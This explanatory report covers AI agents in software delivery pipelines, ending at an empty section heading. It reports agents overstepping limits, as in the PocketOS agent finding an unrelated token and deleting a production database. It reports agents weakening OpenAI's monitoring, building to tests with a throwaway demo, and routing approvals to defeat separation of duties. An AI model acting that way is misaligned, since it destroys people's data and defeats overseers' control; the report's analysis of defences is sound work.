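# Safety, audit and compliance when AI runs the delivery of mission-critical software

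## Delivery pipelines and the work people do in them

A delivery pipeline is the automated sequence that builds, tests, approves and releases a change to software. Engineers often call it CI/CD, short for continuous integration and continuous delivery. A change is any alteration to code, configuration, data or infrastructure that can affect a running system. Production is the live system that patients, drivers or customers depend on.

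For most of these pipelines' history, machines handled the repetitive steps and people made the decisions in between. AI agents now make some of those decisions. An agent is an AI model that plans steps and carries them out with tools such as a code repository or a cloud account. It can write a patch, run the tests, read the failures and try again. In some organisations, its work goes live before anyone has read it.

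A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people, and mission-critical if its failure stops an organisation's essential work, whether or not anyone is harmed. An infusion pump, which pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, is safety-critical. A bank's payment service is mission-critical, since an outage stops customers from paying, though it rarely hurts them. Ambulance dispatch software is both.

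### One change, from request to monitoring

For example, the pump's dose-limit check might have a fault. When a nurse enters the patient's weight and a flow rate, the pump calculates the dose per kilogram and refuses anything above a limit, but the faulty check runs only when the nurse enters the flow rate. If the nurse types 80 kg for an 8 kg infant, enters the flow rate and then corrects the weight, the flow stays the same. The pump had calculated the dose as 5 micrograms per kilogram per minute, but the true dose is 50, and no alarm sounds. A small change would fix this by running the check again whenever the weight changes.

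Delivery begins with a request. Someone at the manufacturer reads the hospital's complaint, reproduces the fault, judges how dangerous it is and writes down what the pump should do instead. Reviewers and testers later check the code against that description, so an error in it can pass through both review and testing.

A developer writes the fix and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that stays outside the main code until someone merges it. A second developer reads it and asks questions, such as whether the check also reruns when the nurse switches to a different drug. After the merge, the pipeline builds the software, turning the source code into the file that the pump will run. People do little at this stage beyond writing the build script and fixing it when it breaks.

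The pipeline runs the automated tests, while testers load the new version onto a real pump and measure what comes out of the tube. Someone also has to interpret the results, because some tests are "flaky" and occasionally fail when nothing is wrong with the code. Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda (2025), in *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines*, list interpreting flaky tests among the decisions that still delay an otherwise automated pipeline, along with choosing how to roll back a bad release and deciding when to extend a trial release to more users.

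The next step is approval, a gate that a change cannot pass until it meets a stated condition. One common condition is separation of duties, the rule that whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve it. Medical devices must meet further conditions. ISO 13485 governs the manufacturer's quality management system, and IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle. *DevOps in an ISO 13485 Regulated Environment* (Lie, Sánchez-Gordón and Colomo-Palacios, 2020) explains that the manufacturer must record every update so that each change can be traced through objective evidence over the product's whole life. No feature may be released until every required activity is complete. Traditionally, a quality manager checked that evidence and signed.

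The manufacturer then releases the fix, perhaps to a few wards first, and engineers watch the error logs and complaints. One of them has the authority to stop the rollout or restore the old version. If an infant receives an overdose anyway, somebody has to explain the decision to the hospital and the regulator, and possibly to a court. Accountability here means this duty of an identifiable party to justify its conduct to someone entitled to judge it and impose consequences. Agents can attempt to write, review and monitor the fix, but accountability is harder to hand over to them because they have no licence to lose and no money to pay damages.

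### Safety, auditability and compliance

A release can be safe, compliant or auditable without being the other two. Auditability means that an outsider can later establish what someone did, on what evidence and with whose authority.

Suppose the developer repairs the weight fault correctly but, in a hurry, installs the new version on the ward's pumps without a ticket or test report. The pumps are now safer, but nobody can reconstruct what changed, and the manufacturer has broken its duty to keep records.

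Suppose the request contained a mistake, and its author wrote a limit of 50 where the pharmacist meant 5. The developer codes 50, the reviewer confirms that the code matches the request, the tests pass, the quality manager signs, and every document is filed. An auditor could trace the whole change and might find no missing step, even though the change could kill a patient.

Good records can expose a compliance breach. If a developer writes a correct fix, logs everything and then approves the fix alone, the change is safe and easy to audit, but the log shows that it violated separation of duties.

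Agents are likely to widen the gap between the pump's paperwork and how the pump actually behaves. They can produce tickets, test reports and explanations with very little effort, so an organisation that hands them the work may have more records than ever without being any surer that 50 was the right number.

### Authority within the pipeline and over it

Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan (2026) argue in *From Assistance to Agency* that the central problem with agents in pipelines is "authority transfer", meaning which operational decisions an organisation delegates, under what constraints, and with what recourse when things go wrong. They consider this more pressing than making agents better at repairs.

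The main distinction is between two kinds of permission. Data-plane authority lets an agent act within the pipeline's rules, for example by writing a patch or rerunning a failed test. Control-plane authority lets it change those rules, including approval gates, deployment policies, workflow definitions and the thresholds that trigger a rollback.

An agent that rewrites the pump's dose check and reruns the tests is using data-plane authority. If it can also edit the list of tests that a release must pass, it has control-plane authority. A bad patch affects one release and must first pass the tests and a review, but a weakened test list affects every later release and may go unnoticed until a bad patch gets through.

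Barnes and colleagues examined research prototypes and the public documentation of commercial products from GitHub, GitLab, Amazon, Google and several smaller vendors. No publicly documented system they examined gave agents control-plane authority without human approval. Usually the agent proposed a change through a pull request and a person decided whether to merge it. They also found no system that formally verified the agent's behaviour or had safety constraints independent of the surrounding infrastructure. The permissions, reviews and policy gates around the agents kept them safe. The control plane is therefore sensitive, because an agent that can alter the gates can loosen its own limits.

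The finding rests on limited evidence. Barnes and colleagues chose representative systems and did not attempt a systematic review, and they acknowledge that vendors' documents may be incomplete or shaped by marketing. The finding also does not cover what companies do privately in their own repositories.

Coding agents already propose changes to pipeline files. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, studied the work of five agents in public GitHub projects and found 2,383 pull requests that changed pipeline configuration. Of these, 67.77% were merged, compared with 71.80% of the agents' other pull requests. Configuration edits made up 7,817 of 711,923 file changes, or about 1.1%. Builds succeeded at nearly the same rate when the agent had changed the configuration (75.59%) as when it had not (74.87%), and Ghaleb concludes that the configuration changes are as reliable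 as ordinary code. That conclusion is generous, because a passing build is weak evidence that a pipeline change was good when removing a demanding test also makes the build more likely to pass.

The two kinds of authority are also harder to separate in practice than on paper. In the pipeline that Baqar and colleagues describe, an agent may "quarantine" a flaky test so that its failures no longer block a release. They treat this as a routine decision and cap how often the agent may make it. But quarantining a test removes a condition from the gate, which looks much like a small change to the rules.

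Barnes and colleagues worry that an agent's authority will expand gradually. An organisation lets an agent write patches, then edit workflow files, and later adjust release thresholds. Each extension seems reasonable at the time, but by the end the agent effectively controls what ships. Agents also don't always wait to be given authority. OpenAI said that two of its agents weakened an internal monitoring system during routine coding tasks in October 2026 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*).

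### From suggestion to unreviewed release

Several authors have proposed scales of autonomy. The scale in *Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording what coding agents do and on what evidence, runs from suggesting changes to releasing them without review.

| Level in Soei | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| L0 Suggest | Propose code | Applies every change |
| L1 Assisted edit | Edit files in a workspace | Approves each step |
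| L2 Verified edit | Edit and hand back finished work without approval at each step | Reviews only what remains unverified or contested |
| L3 Multi-agent autonomy | Run sessions and sub-agents that build on each other's work | Audits samples |
| L4 Unattended delivery | Merge and deploy within a policy | Sets the policy and reviews the audit |

The important threshold is L2, below the top level, because from there on some of the code may go unread. At L4, the release happens without anyone present. Under this scheme, an agent receives a level for one class of task once its test results meet a set standard. It automatically loses that level if later evidence is unfavourable, for instance after an upgrade to the underlying model.

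Kagai (2026), in *Governance Models for Agentic Software Delivery*, describes similar levels for release decisions, using the example of a payment service that needs an update during a major sales event. At Level 2, the agent studies the traffic, proposes a cautious trial release and waits for a person to approve it. At Level 3, it proceeds alone within limits people set beforehand, such as requiring at least 99.5% of transactions to succeed. People no longer approve each increase in traffic, but the agent calls for help when it nears a limit. Kagai suggests that a company might run routine releases at Level 3 and keep changes to the database structure at Level 2.

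Others similarly tie autonomy to the kind of change. In an example from *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), updates to third-party components run unattended, while any change to the login module needs a plan that a person has approved. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026) lets verified changes merge automatically at its highest level but keeps human review for high-risk parts of the code, however confident the AI is.

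These are designs, and there is little evidence for their thresholds. Baqar and colleagues set unusually specific ones. Their agents reach the top tier, where they can promote releases unaided, after 100 deployments with a 95% success rate and no policy violations. That record establishes little, because an agent that broke policy in 3% of its deployments would still have about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of completing 100 without a violation. The rule also allows five failed deployments in the hundred. That may be acceptable for the web dashboard on which Baqar and colleagues tried their design, with partly simulated results, but it would be inappropriate for software that enforces a dose limit.

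### How far organisations have gone

The best recent figures on practice come from an August 2026 survey by the technology news site VentureBeat. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 27% of the 140 respondents already let some low-risk agents make production changes without human review. Another 20% were building towards this within a year, and 35% ruled it out for the foreseeable future. A further 16% deployed no autonomous agents, and the rest were unsure.

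Among organisations that deploy agents, the share allowing such changes or preparing to allow them fell, perhaps surprisingly, from 75% in July to 56% in August. More of the August respondents had the final say over AI purchases, which might explain part of the fall, but the share also dropped within that group, from 88% to 61%. The two surveys drew on separate groups of self-selected readers and panel members, which gives some reason to doubt a one-month swing. Failures in front of customers may have made organisations more cautious, though the survey did not establish the cause. Plumb reports that 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents or AI features before deployment had seen at least one pass internal testing and then fail in front of customers in the previous year.

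OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeeded without human help on work inside the company. The estimate was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model), 35% for launching those runs, and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. For all research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may not account for the whole rise.

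The serving code is the closest of these to the software that a delivery pipeline delivers, and the agents needed help or failed on it about three times in four. Some of those failures are easy to miss. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work that looks finished can need substantial correction. Monitoring seems easier to delegate than writing code in this setting. But the agents completed only 79% of monitoring tasks alone, and a research laboratory can tolerate that more easily than a hospital ward can.

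## Limiting what an agent can do in production

Agents will get some tasks wrong, and the harm depends largely on what they can do in the live system. An agent that can only read logs might produce a bad diagnosis, but one that can delete a database might destroy it before anyone has read its diagnosis.

### How an agent gets power over a live system

Suppose the pump manufacturer runs a server that sends updated dose limits to the pumps on each ward. The updates have been arriving late, and an engineer asks an agent to find out why.

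To reach the server, the agent needs an identity, which is the name the server uses to recognise who is making a request. As *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) explains, an agent may have its own identity or act on behalf of someone else, in this case the engineer.

A credential proves the identity and is often a token, a long string of characters that the agent sends with each request. The server usually can't tell who is using the token, so a copy works as well for an agent or a thief as it does for the engineer.

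The server then looks up the identity's role, which is a list of permitted actions. The engineer's role might include reading logs, restarting the service and deleting the database of dose limits.

The agent also needs a tool, such as a command line or an API (an interface through which programs send each other requests). A tool can limit the agent to part of what its role allows. If the agent's only tool reads logs, the agent can't delete anything, even if it has the engineer's role and that role allows deletion. A general-purpose command line lets the agent do everything the role allows.

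When an agent issues a command, the server checks the agent's credential and role, and runs the command if both are in order. It doesn't check whether the command is sensible, so an authorized agent could delete a database in response to late updates.

The easiest way to set up an agent is to let it use the engineer's credentials, but this undermines separation of duties. A pipeline enforces that rule by blocking any change that the same identity wrote and approved. An agent could write a change under a bot account and then approve it with the engineer's token. The log would show two parties, although no person had looked at the change. If the engineer's role also allows direct changes to production, the agent can skip the pipeline and run a command that a person might have hesitated to run.

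### Instructions and enforced refusals

If an agent's role has no permission to delete, the server rejects its delete commands regardless of how the model interpreted its instructions. Many teams use prompts to tell the agent what not to do, but the model processes those instructions along with all its other input, and may misinterpret them or treat them as not applicable.

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, instructed three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, but the models still let through 78% of the dangerous operations. That figure includes cases where a model asked for confirmation, because Jing assumed that an agent working alone would approve its own request. The models would therefore probably do better with a person there to answer.

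Jing also built a gate outside the model that checked each proposed action against fixed rules, and added a sandbox, a confined environment that the operating system enforces. Attempts to get around the rules succeeded 7.7% of the time with both in place, 30.8% with the gate alone, and 98.3% with neither. The full setup also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, which would tempt a busy team to switch it off.

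Models also differ widely in what they refuse. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) ran eight attack scenarios against 15 models and found refusal rates from 38% to 100% among those with complete results. The most expensive model refused only half of the attacks. A company that relies on the model's judgement may therefore get a different level of protection each time it changes models.

### The Kiro disruption at AWS

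In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers what they are spending, was interrupted for 13 hours in one region in mainland China. According to GeekWire's account of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

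According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, Amazon's coding agent Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it pushes a change, but in this case it had its operator's permissions. In the Financial Times's *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, employees said the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator. The engineers involved would normally have needed a second person's approval, but in this case they did not.

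Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It describes the event as extremely limited and says no customer contacted it about the interruption.

Amazon is right that anyone with that role could have deleted the environment, but an engineer who knew that customers were using the service might have looked for a smaller fix. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that the engineers let Kiro make its changes without human intervention. One senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

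The Financial Times also reported a second disruption involving AI tools. Amazon said the claim that this disruption affected AWS was entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

After the December incident, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access. How much this helps depends on what the reviewer sees. If the reviewer approves only an engineer's access, the agent can later make a deletion that the reviewer never saw.

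### Amazon's retail outages

Another dispute, in March 2026, concerned Amazon's shopping site, which had four serious incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure that stopped customers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) sets out the conflicting accounts. The Financial Times reported that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that this line was gone by the time of the meeting. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, had promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

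Tom's Hardware's *Amazon calls engineers to address issues caused by use of AI tools* repeats a claim that senior engineers would now have to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

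NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" across 335 important Amazon systems, during which engineers needed two reviews before deployment. This doesn't necessarily contradict Amazon's denial, because the rule covered every change, whether or not AI was involved.

If Amazon's account is correct, tighter permissions for the agent would not have helped, because the agent only gave advice and a person acted on it. Amazon also says its systems let the error affect more than it should have. That suggests limiting how much of the site any one change can affect, whether a person or an agent makes it.

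### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database with a single request to its cloud provider, Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

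The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found a mismatch between credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searched for a token that would allow the deletion, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane says the company had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it also allowed deletions across the whole account.

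The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the production data on the volume and the backups that Railway kept there. The next morning, the rental companies had no record of the customers who came to collect their cars.

One of the agent's written rules, as the agent quoted it afterwards, prohibited destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asked for them. Git manages versions of code, so read literally, the rule didn't cover a cloud volume. Rules written in prose often have gaps like this, and the model has to fill them by guessing what the author meant. Crane concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

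According to Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), the request carried a valid token, so the API executed it. Users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in Railway's web dashboard, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained the difference in a forum thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026).

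Crane says that Railway offered no way to restrict a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens did exist, including ones for a single project, but concedes that Railway did not make the choice obvious.

Railway also kept off-site backups for disasters. It had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Railway now delays deletions made through the API by 48 hours too.

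### Treating models as insiders

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a general case for such controls in an essay on 10 October 2026, "Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era". He compares a model to an employee with access to important systems. He argues that any capable actor with such access can make mistakes or be compromised, so a company should design its controls accordingly. He doesn't assume that models are malicious, as Financial Express' *'Insider risks'* reports.

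NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) lists Nadella's seven principles. Under the one he calls independent controls, a company decides what a model can access, and the model can't grant itself further permissions or override its safeguards. He summarises this as a need to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

Nadella also wants an "emergency brake" that would always let an authorised person pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task (Mijares Torres, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI*). That would help with an agent that works for hours, but it would not have helped PocketOS, because nobody can notice a problem, understand it and press a button in nine seconds. The system has to refuse or delay fast, destructive commands automatically.

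### Separate identities and narrow credentials

According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, industry guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity with a specific scope. The company can then give the agent fewer permissions than an engineer has, and can cut off the agent without locking out the engineer. Separate identities matter more as agents gain access to more systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that a single agent may hold credentials for customer records, email, cloud infrastructure and payments at once. In May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies in the United States and other countries issued guidance on agents that lists privilege escalation and gaps in accountability among the new risks.

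Identity is harder to track when agents delegate to other agents. An engineer may instruct a planning agent, which instructs a second agent, which calls a tool. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) points out that ordinary access control typically checks only the most recent caller. This can lead to the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with little authority induces a more powerful program to misuse its authority.

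Tallam's remedy is to make authority shrink at each step. If C₁, C₂ and C₃ are the sets of actions open to the engineer, the planner and the second agent, the second agent may do only what lies in all three:

C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ C₃

For example, suppose the engineer may read logs, restart the server and delete the database. The planner may read logs and restart the server, and the second agent may read logs and delete the database. As a chain, they can only read logs, because that is the only permission all three share. The rule does not prevent deletion if all three have permission to delete, as they do when agents inherit the engineer's role.

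A credential can also be limited to one task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that companies settled for broad roles because nobody could reset an employee's permissions for every job. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work. The system then doesn't issue credentials the task doesn't need, so nobody can misuse them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes a narrower form, in which the agent receives a credential only for the action it is about to perform.

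In the PocketOS case, the agent used a token that nobody had given it. Narrow credentials therefore limit an agent only if the company also removes old credentials from the files that the agent can read.

Narrow access also causes interruptions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* warns that users who have to approve every extension of access are likely to approve broad ones to get on with the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends requiring explicit authorisation for any extra access, but this adds little protection if people grant it without considering the request.

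GitHub's products show the same pressure. When its Copilot agent submits code, by default a person must approve the repository's automated workflows before they run, because the workflows may have access to tokens and secrets. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn off this requirement to get test results sooner (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

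### Authorisation outside the agent's machine

An agent that can change its own software can also change any permission checks in that software. Kodathala's design moves these checks to a gateway on a separate machine. The gateway checks which user's verified message started the work, then compares the proposed action with a policy that the agent can neither read nor edit. It supplies the password or token only after approving the action, so the agent's machine holds no long-lived credentials.

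In Kodathala's tests, the gateway reduced successful attacks to zero for all 15 models. That result applies only to commands that pass through the gateway. When Kodathala left the agents' built-in command-line and file tools switched on, the model used those and bypassed the gateway entirely. The gateway also doesn't block destructive actions that the policy allows a user to take, even when an agent takes them on the user's behalf.

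### Commands that nobody can undo

Engineers can repair most mistakes in a pipeline, for example by rolling back a bad release, but they can't undo deleting the only copy of a database or sending a payment that the bank can't recall. For these commands, the strongest safeguard is a second party who must approve the specific command before it runs.

The approval has to apply to exactly what will run. In an early version of Jing's system, the gate checked only a description of the action, so an agent could get a harmless script approved and then swap in another. The later version uses a content hash, a short value computed from a file's contents that in practice changes if the contents change. The gate records the script's hash when it grants approval. The system computes the hash again just before running the script and refuses to run it if the two differ. Each approval works only once. *L3M*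 (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which no party both writes a program and runs it.

The second party also has to be independent. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that someone who asks Copilot for a change can't supply the required approval for it. Otherwise, the requester and the agent would count as two parties. But GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced an option, off by default, that lets an AI reviewer's approval count towards the required number. Jing cites a warning that agents can defeat separation of duties by routing approvals through one another. Some laws require an independent approver, and for an irreversible command it seems sensible to require a person even where the law doesn't.

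A delay and a separate backup protect the data if the approval fails. Railway delays deletions by 48 hours, and they can be reversed during that time. The backup should sit under a different account, with credentials that the agent cannot obtain, so that the command that deletes the data cannot also delete the backup. One television production may have lacked such a backup. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season and months of work.

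### Keeping agents away from the gates

An agent with control-plane authority could switch off any of these controls. Pipeline files often sit in the same repository as the code, so an agent that can change the code may also be able to change the pipeline files. The company can store the gates and policies somewhere the agent can't write, or require a person to approve any change to them. Jing's system keeps the rules, the gate and the log outside the agent's write access. In *L3M*, an agent can pass permissions to the agents it creates but can never grant any to itself.

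### Which defences would have stopped the incidents

| Defence | Kiro, December 2025 | Amazon retail, March 2026 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agent identity with a smaller role | Yes, if the role excluded deletion | No, a person acted on the advice | Not alone, because the agent found another token |
| Short-lived credentials for one task | Yes, if the task did not include deletion | No | Yes, if they had replaced the token in the file |
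| Authorisation outside the agent's machine | Only with a policy narrower than the engineer's role | No, unless it also covered the engineer | Yes, if the gateway alone held the token |
| Second person approves irreversible commands | Yes, if that person saw the deletion | Unclear from the public accounts | Yes, if Railway's API enforced it |
| Backups the agent cannot reach | No, though they might have shortened the outage | Unclear | No, but they made recovery possible |
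| No agent write access to gates | No sign that it mattered | No sign that it mattered | No sign that it mattered |

Two-party approval is the only defence in the table that would have stopped both deletions without anyone having to predict how the agent would get its access. The cloud provider's API has to enforce it, because the PocketOS agent never went through a pipeline. For Kiro, a role with fewer permissions would probably have been the simplest fix. Write access to the gates was not visibly involved in these three cases, but the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring show why it still matters.

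## Testing software when AI writes both the code and the tests

Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do in production, but they don't make its code correct. Pipelines rely mainly on tests to check that. An agent can now write a function, write its tests and run them within minutes, and the value of a passing result depends on whether the tests could have failed if the code were wrong.

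### When a passed test is evidence

A passed test supports the code only if faulty code would probably have failed it. The strength of the evidence is a ratio:

P(pass | the code is correct) / P(pass | the code is faulty)

If correct code always passes a test and faulty code passes one time in ten, a pass multiplies the odds that the code is correct by ten. If faulty code always passes too, a pass leaves those odds unchanged. This happens when the test's author has made the same mistake as the code's author.

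Suppose the pump manufacturer wants the pump to read each patient's weight from the hospital's records, so that nurses no longer type it in. The dose limit is 5 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The hospital stores weights in pounds, but the manufacturer leaves this out of its request, and the agent assumes kilograms.

An 8 kg infant weighs about 17.6 pounds. At 80 micrograms per minute, the infant receives 80 / 8 = 10 micrograms per kilogram per minute, which is twice the limit. The agent's code calculates 80 / 17.6 ≈ 4.5 and allows the dose. The agent then writes a test with a recorded weight of 17.6, a rate of 80 and the expected result "allow", and the test passes. If someone later corrects the units, the test will fail, and the correction will seem to have broken the pump.

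*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case from engineering software in which the model Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading in its program and in its expected test results. The program passed the model's own tests but failed four of five benchmark checks. In 55% of the study's completed submissions that failed, the agent tested too few cases and used checks too general to verify the numbers. In 6%, which may overlap with the 55%, the agent changed the code after testing and didn't test it again.

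In Plumb's report, 61% of respondents had seen at least one tested agent or AI feature go on to fail customers, though this figure doesn't show how often tests miss a fault. Between July and August, the share of respondents using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%, while support for releasing changes on automated results alone fell.

### Tests that lock in a fault

A regression test records what software does now, so that it fails if a later change alters that behaviour. When a model works out the expected behaviour from the code, it may record a fault as correct. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, call the result a fault-enforcing test. They classify each test by running it on both the faulty code and the correct code. In the pump example, with a recorded weight of 17.6 pounds, the categories look like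 this:

| Kind of test | On faulty code | On correct code | Pump example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | Fails | Passes | 80 micrograms per minute, expects "refuse" |
| Fault-enforcing | Passes | Fails | 80 micrograms per minute, expects "allow" |
| Weak | Passes | Passes | 20 micrograms per minute, expects "allow" |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 20 micrograms per minute, expects "refuse" |

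Charoosaei and colleagues took 145 pull requests from three open-source projects, inserted small faults that the projects' own tests missed, and had a model write tests for the faulty versions. Between 8% and 17% of the generated tests enforced the fault, depending on the project, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. After several more changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still protected their faults.

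The usual way of generating tests makes this worse. The model revises a test until it passes on the code being tested, and existing tools discard tests that keep failing, even though those failures may reveal a fault in the code. Charoosaei and colleagues kept those tests to count them, but the usual method would have discarded every test that revealed a fault.

The percentages are based on artificial faults and on the assumption that nobody checked the generated tests. Review would remove some of the bad tests, although the title of *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) suggests that it may not remove many.

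### Separating the test writer from the code

One remedy is to hide the code from whoever writes the tests. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) gave five models a plain-language requirement without code or examples. The expected results they produced agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program under test.

The study covered only ten real bugs, and the researchers wrote each requirement by looking at how developers had fixed the bug, so it addressed exactly what the program got wrong. The pump request, however, doesn't mention pounds, so a second model given only that request might also use kilograms.

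A separate tester is more clearly useful for finding what the author forgot to test. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), an agent built a document service that correctly tied each cursor, a marker of how far someone has read through a list, to one user. The agent never tested this behavior. The researchers then introduced a fault by tying the cursor to a login session instead. All the agent's tests still passed, but an independent verifier found the fault. The researchers found no case where the code and tests reflected the same misreading of the specification, possibly because the agent was strong and the specifications were precise.

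The agent that writes the code shouldn't see all the tests. In *Building to the Test* (2026), an agent that could run the acceptance tests put the behaviour those tests checked into a throwaway demo. The software library the user had asked for was either unused or missing.

### Repeating the Knight-Leveson experiment

If one program may contain an unnoticed mistake, another option is to write several and compare their answers. This is N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s. Separate teams write the same program from one specification, the system runs all the versions, and the majority answer wins. If each of three versions fails independently with probability p, the majority fails with probability

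3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 0.001, this is about 3 in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million for a single version.

The calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program without communicating, and found that the programs failed together far more often than independence predicts. Writing several versions was also expensive, so the method remained rare outside a few high-assurance systems. Agents make extra versions cheap, which has revived interest in the method.

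*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with agents. The researchers combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations. Each configuration wrote the original program, which decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an entry test of 200 cases. They then ran those 48 programs on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

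They used each program's failure rate to calculate how often two or more would fail on the same input by chance:

expected coincident failures = 1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁)

P₀ is the probability that no program fails on an input, and P₁ is the probability that exactly one does. The expected number was 115.36, and the observed number was 429.

Most of the failing programs made the same geometry mistake. Two conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than necessary, because a circle with the longest side as its diameter already covers them. The programs therefore reported that the points didn't fit when they did.

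Changing the coding tool or the language didn't remove the error. In 158 pairs of programs from different tools, both programs failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Majority voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took each group's majority answer. Single programs failed an average of 387.44 times, compared with 130.99 for groups. 11,844 groups (68%) had no failures, compared with 27 of the 48 single programs (56%).

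The means somewhat exaggerate the benefit of voting. One program failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all failures by single programs, and voting is very good at overruling one bad program. Without that program, the single-program mean would have been about 173.

Majority voting didn't remove the shared mistake. The groups that failed did so on about 416 inputs on average, and the worst failed on 419. A typical group therefore either got everything right or, if two of its three programs had made the common error, failed on nearly all the inputs that triggered it. Three independent programs that each failed on 387 inputs in a million would have produced a wrong majority less than once in the whole test.

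### Twelve models on 224 problems

The missile program is a single, famous task. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. Among programs that passed a few basic tests, the average program had a 0.88 chance of passing every test for its problem. Voting raised this to 0.90 with three programs and 0.91 with five.

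They also compared the improvement with what independent failures would have allowed:

effectiveness = actual improvement from voting / improvement expected under independence

Effectiveness was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five, so adding two versions gained almost nothing by this measure. When all the programs came from one model, effectiveness fell to 0.27 for three and 0.24 for five. Mixing languages helped a little, and changing the wording of the prompt made hardly any difference. A team that runs the same model three times and takes a vote should therefore expect only about a quarter of the benefit that the independence formula predicts.

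Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This matters for a pump because an infant's weight is near the edge of the permitted range. Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 faulty programs and found that failures that looked different often had the same cause.

No combination beat the best single model. The strongest pair reached 0.97, while one of its members reached 0.98 alone. Stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, though programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together. Most of the models were small or old by late 2026 standards, so a mix of current models might do better.

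### Two checks that shared one definition

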